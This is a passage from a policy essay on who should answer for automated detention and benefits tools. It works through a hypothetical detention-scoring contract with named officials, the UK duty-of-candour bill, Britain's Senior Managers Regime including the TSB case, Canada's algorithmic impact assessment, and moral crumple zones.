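An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages, gives the contractor a financial reason to prevent harm. Under the European clauses, the supplier covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights. Tomas's claim for nineteen days in custody would probably not be covered unless he could show a misuse of his data. In a detention contract, the indemnity should cover harm from faults that the contractor knew about or should have found, and the agency should pay for harm from its own choices, such as the threshold.

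A heavy indemnity can also discourage a contractor from recording faults, because it must pay for every known one. One solution is to cap what the contractor owes for faults it reports promptly and remove the cap for faults it conceals.

### How far a duty of candour would reach

If passed, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill would make some concealment a crime in Britain. It would require public bodies and officials to help inquiries with full disclosure, even when the evidence harms their own position. The bill passed from the House of Commons to the House of Lords in July 2026 and was still there on 26 November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*.

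The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a two-stage duty. Anyone covered must first tell an inquiry, without waiting to be asked, if their acts may be relevant or they hold relevant information. They must then provide whatever the inquiry directs them to. According to Somers-Joce's *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour* (2025), a breach could lead to two years in prison under the version of the bill introduced in 2025.

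The duty would apply to companies that provide services under a direct contract with a public authority. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* quotes the government's example, a software company in a scandal similar to Horizon. Fujitsu would therefore have owed the duty. A language-model developer that sold only to an integrator might not owe it, unless it had health and safety responsibilities connected to the incident.

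The duty applies to public inquiries and coroners' investigations, though ministers could extend it to other investigations. It would not have given a subpostmaster Fujitsu's error log at a criminal trial, or Tomas his points breakdown at a detention hearing. An inquiry usually begins years after the harm, so the contract still has to provide evidence for individual cases.

### Writing the names into Tomas's contract

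Suppose Tomas's agency starts again and puts people's names in the contract. Ines Moreau, the system owner, is named as the official accountable for the tool. Karl Lindgren, a deputy director with no detention targets, signs the risk acceptance. Amara Diallo answers appeals and can release people. The contractor names its chief engineer, Paul Reiss, who must sign each test report and give evidence if a court asks.

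Before signing, Lindgren has testers take 500 old files in which the tool counted a missed hearing and compare them with the court's address records. In 75 of them (15%), the court had sent the summons to an address the person had already left. Lindgren refuses to sign until Reiss changes the formula so that these missed hearings add no points, which would make Tomas's score 44.

In the spring, the minister asks for fewer releases, and the policy office proposes lowering the threshold from 70 to 60. The contract forbids the change until Reiss has tested it on last year's files and Moreau has approved the result in writing. The test shows that 90 of 1,000 people would move from release to detention. Moreau may still approve the change, but a parliamentary committee could later ask her why, and she could not claim she was unaware of its effect.

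Moreau can suspend the tool at any time without paying a penalty. Lindgren can suspend it if she refuses. His approval expires after a year. Any case officer can set aside a recommendation and report a fault to Reiss, who must reply within two working days and tell Moreau whether the same fault affects other files.

If another error put Tomas in detention, his lawyer could ask Diallo for a review. The contractor would have 24 hours to supply the points that made up the score, and Diallo would have another 48 to decide, so Tomas could be home in three days instead of nineteen. Diallo would also report the error to Moreau, who can correct the formula for everyone else.

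### Counting the minutes

None of this helps if the officers have too many cases. Suppose 20 officers each spend six hours a day reviewing recommendations. Together they have

20 × 6 × 60 = 7,200 minutes,

so 480 recommendations a day leave 15 minutes for each. If the agency expands the tool to 1,440 recommendations without hiring anyone, each gets five minutes.

The real loss is greater if officers have to explain only their rejections, as with IPIC. Suppose 10% of the recommendations are wrong and each rejection takes ten extra minutes to explain. With 480 recommendations, explaining the 48 rejections takes 480 minutes and leaves 14 minutes to read each file. With 1,440 recommendations, explaining the 144 rejections takes 1,440 minutes and leaves four minutes per file.

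The agency would need 60 officers to keep the original 15 minutes for each recommendation. It could instead divide the time unevenly. If 400 of the 1,440 recommendations were to detain, spending 15 minutes on each would take 6,000 minutes and leave just over a minute for each recommendation to release. This would protect people from wrongful detention but make release almost automatic, and the agency would have to defend that choice openly.

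Real workloads can be much larger. Mackler reports that ICE has hired 13 companies to locate people, and that each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month. If each received the maximum, ICE would have 650,000 results to check every month. At 15 minutes each, this would take 162,500 hours, or about 1,290 officers working six hours a day for 21 days.

The contract for Tomas's tool should therefore set a daily limit of 480 recommendations. After that, the software would still show officers each file, but without a score. Moreau could raise the limit only by signing a statement of how many officers are available and how many minutes each file would get. The contractor should not earn more for each extra recommendation, or it will have a reason to press her to sign.

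## Should one named person answer?

The redrafted contract for Tomas's tool states in advance what Ines Moreau, Karl Lindgren and Amara Diallo must each answer for. The agencies behind the real systems rarely assigned responsibility so clearly, and the person formally responsible often had little control over the tool.

| System | Responsible on paper | Controlled the outcome | What contractors did | Who bore the consequences |
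|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's detention tool in New York | The officer and supervisor in each case | Headquarters, which changed the tool, and supervisors, who nearly always chose detention | Rented out jail beds; no known software supplier | Detained people, without compensation |
| Home Office tagging tool | The official who signed each review | Whoever set the rules for the harm score | Capita and others ran the tagging service | People who had to keep wearing tags |
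| Mobile Fortify | The officer in the street | CBP, which ran the matching, and ICE, which told officers to trust it | NEC supplied the matching software | People detained after a wrong match |
| Michigan's MiDAS | The agency's director, named on the notices | Agency managers, who set the rules | FAST built the system; CSG managed the project and advised on policy | People wrongly accused, then state taxpayers |
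| Robodebt | The department's secretary | Ministers and senior officials | PwC advised; debt collectors pursued some of the money | Almost 400,000 people, then federal taxpayers |

In the detention, tagging and face recognition cases, the official who signed could at best change one person's result. In Michigan and Australia, the head of the agency had power over the software but was slow to use it. Sharon Moffett-Massey switched off Michigan's automatic findings sixteen months after she became director, and in Australia Kathryn Campbell had Robodebt's averaging restarted. The person given the duty therefore needs both power over the software and a reason to look for faults before anyone complains.

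### What a name adds

A named official can be made to answer for how the parts of a system work together. In the Michigan lawsuit, the court matched each fault to a separate defendant, so nobody had to defend the whole procedure. If the state had given one official the duty to ensure that accused people could understand and reply to the accusation, that official would have been answerable no matter who drafted the form.

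Naming someone also changes what an investigator has to prove. Australia's anti-corruption commission needed Mark Withnell's own testimony to establish what he knew, and prosecutors could not use it. An official with a duty to find out how a system works is at fault for not asking. Moreau would breach that duty if she approved a threshold of 60 without seeing how many more people would be detained.

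When a judge summoned the officers who had detained M-J-M-A- in Oregon, they could describe the scan and the arrest, but they had not chosen the app or decided that it was safe to use. Loi and Spielkamp argue that people get an answer in name only if they can question a tool's user but not the others who share responsibility. They also accept that officials can answer to an auditor acting on the public's behalf. An agency with good reason not to publish a name could therefore still give it to an auditor or a judge.

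This is a strong case in principle, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that it holds only if the official expects questions about their reasoning from somebody who cares whether it is right.

### What happened when British banks had to name people

Britain has tested individual accountability on a large scale in finance. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The quotation appears in the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers.

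The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map of how these fit together. Firms must assign certain duties, such as overseeing outsourcing, to a senior manager. Managers must take "reasonable steps" to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules, including when they delegate work. A manager who checks carefully has not broken this rule if something still goes wrong.

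One case closely resembles the problem of a government agency that buys software. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. TSB's Spanish parent owned the contractor, SABIS, which relied on other suppliers.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was personally responsible for the relationship with SABIS. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the suppliers' assurances contained caveats. Abarca attested that TSB could rely on the letter, but he did not check whether SABIS had examined those assurances critically. The board's papers did not include the letter.

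The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after a discount for settling (*Final Notice*, 2023). Relying too heavily on the contractor's word was enough to make him liable, and the PRA did not need to show that he knew the platform would fail. Nor did it accept that having the right terms in the suppliers' contracts was sufficient. Abarca had once been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he had the inside knowledge that Dennis Thompson wanted in an overseer, but it is less clear that he had the independence Thompson also wanted.

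It is harder to tell whether the regime changed behaviour across the industry. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said it had brought meaningful improvements, though the PRA urged caution because it regulates the firms it surveyed. About 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A separate survey asked bank staff whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is mildly encouraging, but the survey covered more staff over time and had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

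Few people have been penalised. By 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, had opened 68 investigations since 2017, closed about half of them and issued final notices to two people, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* reports that a case in mid-2024 was only the third successful action by either regulator against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules. The law firm Linklaters estimates that there is about one open FCA investigation for every 5,000 senior manager posts.

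Firms rarely reported disciplining their own senior managers either. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 reports of action against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, compared with about 7,850 senior posts. The PRA called the number modest. The figures could mean that managers became more careful or that misconduct seldom had consequences, and the evaluation does not show which.

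The PRA says it uses the regime mainly for supervision. In letters to firms, it increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with a particular risk, so the name is useful before anything has gone wrong. A government auditor could also ask who will find out how often the court sends summonses to old addresses, and by what date.

The UK government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, which it published in April 2026, proposes removing the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from statute and leaving them to the regulators. Firms could make some senior appointments by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The government would also remove the yearly certification of less senior staff from statute. Several firms had complained that the certificate was a formality that added little to what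 they had already recorded.

The regulators have already made smaller changes, and most of those in the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) took effect on 24 April. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports that many people want to streamline the regime without losing its benefits. The bill for the larger reforms had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). An agency that copies the regime should probably keep the short list of who answers for what and use certificates sparingly.

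Simmons & Simmons also describe the Mills Review, a July 2026 report on AI in retail finance. No response to the review argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. But the review found that managers may struggle to prove they took reasonable steps when AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it. The accountable person is clearly identified in such cases but has a harder time exercising control. The review called for more guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

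An important difference between banking and government is that a bank's regulator is outside the bank and may want something the bank does not, while a government department usually appoints, pays and judges the official it names.

### Canada's senior official and the visa queue

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another person named by the head of the department, responsible for completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before an automated system goes into use. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores the system's risks and assigns it one of four impact levels. The higher the level, the more safeguards the department must adopt.

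In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the assessment for software that sorts overseas applications for temporary visas. The software uses a decision tree, a branching series of questions, to sort applications by complexity. It can find a routine applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an applicant. Officers make the final decision on every application, and they do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis.

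This is a sensible guard against automation bias, because an officer cannot defer to a score she hasn't seen. The immigration department also kept the decision tree after outside reviewers suggested trying more complex models, because the tree was easier to explain. The responsible official should be able to tell an auditor how the software works.

Applicants learn much less. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. The assessment refers to bias tests, audit trails and records of officers' overrides, but repeatedly notes that these are not public. It rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

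Das and colleagues found applicants on Reddit trying to work out the criteria from one another's cases. One person's friend had reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada, and an officer refused the transit visa for insufficient finances. Another applicant wrote that the official estimated wait had risen from around 210 days to more than 390.

These posts do not show that the software caused a refusal or a delay. The sample is also small, since only about 160 of the 3,227 posts (5%) dealt specifically with temporary visas. The study is more convincing on delay, which the assessment barely treats as a harm even though the software's main job is to sort the queue. People with simple cases get the quickest decisions, while someone with a complicated file may miss a wedding or the start of a job.

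The officer cannot explain the wait because the department keeps the sorting rules from her. Canada has named a senior official to answer, and that official could explain the wait, but the applicants abroad who are most affected have no obvious forum in which to ask.

### The person who takes the impact

A named person can also be blamed for failures that were not their fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

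One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct display of the water level in one crucial tank, and they shut off the emergency pumps because a misleading reading made them think there was too much water. Headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage began the accident and had kept the reactor running.

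Aviation law can produce the same result. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software controls most of a modern flight. When sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it. They put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Press reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them.

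Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its screen indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. The evidence is a handful of cases, mostly as the American press reported them, so it shows how such blame arises but not how often.

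If Elish is right about timing, a wrongful detention will seldom produce a moral crumple zone, because it comes to light slowly, in a file or a lawsuit. In New York, officers detained nearly everyone, and there is no record of any of them being punished for it. A release followed by a violent crime is the kind of sudden public event that does produce a moral crumple zone, so officers are most at risk of unfair blame when they release someone.

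The best reply to Elish is to name the system owner as well as the case officer, and to ensure that each has the power to carry out their duties. Before it signs anything, an agency should be able to identify, for each failure someone must answer for, a decision that person could make to prevent it. Moreau can answer for the threshold because nobody may change it without her approval, but she cannot fairly answer for the court's old addresses unless she can demand a check of them or stop counting missed hearings. The same test would show whether Australia's new use case owners have real authority.

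The reply is weaker when a power exists only on paper. Stephen Geskey, by his own account, warned his colleagues in Michigan to no effect. If Moreau suspends a tool the minister likes, she may lose her post within a week. Her formal power makes her position worse, because an inquiry can later fault her for not using it.

One answer is to let Moreau object in writing and to make whoever overrules her take over the duty. In the British government, for example, a department's most senior civil servant can require a written direction from the minister before approving spending that breaches the Treasury's standards. Under a similar rule for software, anyone who later asked why Moreau's objection had failed would learn which minister had overruled her.

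### Should the institution answer instead?

Some people would hold the whole institution to account, one of the four strategies that Mark Bovens describes. The most practical argument for this is that no official could have paid for the settlements in Michigan or Australia. If the PRA had shared Abarca's fine among TSB's customers, each would have received less than two pence.

Institutions also outlast their staff and can make changes that individuals cannot, such as hiring more reviewers or replacing a database. Naming one official may help an agency avoid reform, because it can dismiss that person, announce that it has dealt with the problem and keep using the same formula.

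These are good reasons to keep the state liable, but they do not rule out naming an official too. The PRA fined both TSB and Abarca, and the bank's £18.9 million fine was about 230 times his. Most of the people the PRA consulted thought individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility complemented each other. In government, a wrongly detained person should be able to claim compensation from the state without proving which official was at fault. The named official would separately have to explain what went wrong, but Tomas should not have to wait for his wages while a committee decides whether Moreau was careless.

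Another worry is that sensible people would refuse such a job. In finance, early nervousness about the regime faded, and the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior manager posts in the year to September 2020. But bankers are paid more than most civil servants, so officials may be harder to recruit. It would help to judge officials on whether they took reasonable steps, and to penalise them personally only for serious failures.

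State liability is better at compensating people than at deterring mistakes. A bank pays a fine from its own funds, while taxpayers usually pay for a government's mistakes. The Treasury could charge the cost to the responsible department's budget, but the department might then employ fewer people to review files. The Mills Review credits personal accountability with discouraging firms from treating penalties as just another cost of growth. Governments can also be tempted to treat penalties as a routine cost, especially if the bill arrives after an election.

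### Blame for release and for detention

Making an official answer can also lead to more detention if people notice only one kind of mistake. Suppose a case officer thinks there is a probability p that someone will miss a hearing. If she releases the person and they fail to appear, she expects blame of r. If she detains someone who would have appeared, she expects blame of d. An officer who wants to minimise the blame will detain when

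p × r > (1 − p) × d,

which is the same as

p > d / (r + d).

If r is 30 and d is 2, she will detain anyone whose risk of missing a hearing is above 2/32, or about 6%. If Tomas's risk is 10%, she will detain him, although nine out of ten people like him would turn up.

Suppose the agency names her as the accountable official. If this doubles the blame for both mistakes, the line stays at 6%. If it doubles only the blame for a wrongful release, the line falls to 2/62, or about 3%, and she detains more people. If the agency instead starts examining unnecessary detentions, so that d rises to 10, the line moves to 10/40, or 25%, and she releases Tomas. The effect of naming an official therefore depends on which mistakes that official is blamed for.

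Wrongful detention is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a person in custody would have come to court. An agency can estimate it by assigning files at random, so that officers receive similar cases, and comparing their results. Suppose that for every 100 files, the stricter of two officers releases 20 people, of whom 2 miss their hearings, and the more lenient officer releases 40, of whom 5 miss theirs. The lenient officer's 20 extra releases led to 3 extra missed hearings, so about 17 of those 20 people attended. The stricter officer detained people like those 20, and about 85% of those detentions were wrong.

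This assumes that the lenient officer would also release everyone the stricter one releases, which is only roughly true of real people. It also needs many files, since a difference of three missed hearings could easily be chance. But the agency already holds the necessary records. It could give Moreau the result every quarter, next to the number of people who absconded, and she would have to explain both.

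The method fails in an office that releases almost no one. When New York released or set a bond for about 1% of people, there was no lenient officer to compare with the rest. The agency would have to release a random sample of lower-risk people, which takes political courage, or rely on judges' later decisions.

Even with a good estimate, the agency may be blamed more for releasing someone who commits a crime than for detaining people who would have come to court. A newspaper can print a photograph of the crime's victim, but nobody can say for certain which 17 of the 20 people would have come to court.

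### When the government wants the outcome

These replies assume that the official has a superior who would be unhappy to learn that the tool detains too many people. In New York there was no such superior, and outside scrutiny under the settlement barely changed the detention rate.

Suppose Moreau reports that 85% of the people detained under the lower threshold would have attended their hearings. A minister who wants fewer releases can still leave the threshold at 60. Matching her duty to her power would not help, because the minister can appoint someone who will use that power as the government wishes. Compensation would not help much if the minister considers the cost acceptable. If Moreau's successor follows the policy faithfully, their superiors will probably consider them very accountable.

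Somebody outside the government then has to ask the questions and be able to impose consequences. A court can do this if the practice is unlawful, and its order can be more effective if there is a named person. Judge Hellerstein's injunction left ICE's headquarters in control of the formula. If the law had required ICE to name an owner for the tool, the plaintiffs could have asked the judge to question that person about the missing release recommendation and, if necessary, order it restored.

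Having a named owner for the tool helps a court much less if the government changes the legal basis for detention. After ICE adopted its broader reading of mandatory detention, an owner could truthfully have said that the tool had not decided those cases. Judges could still examine that reading, but the dispute was about the government's policy, not how an official had run the software.

If the law clearly permits the outcome, only the legislature can forbid it, just as it can ban a tool that no official could safely supervise. A parliamentary committee could call Moreau and ask how many people were detained unnecessarily under her threshold. Even if she answered fully and honestly, the committee's majority might still prefer to keep the threshold at 60.
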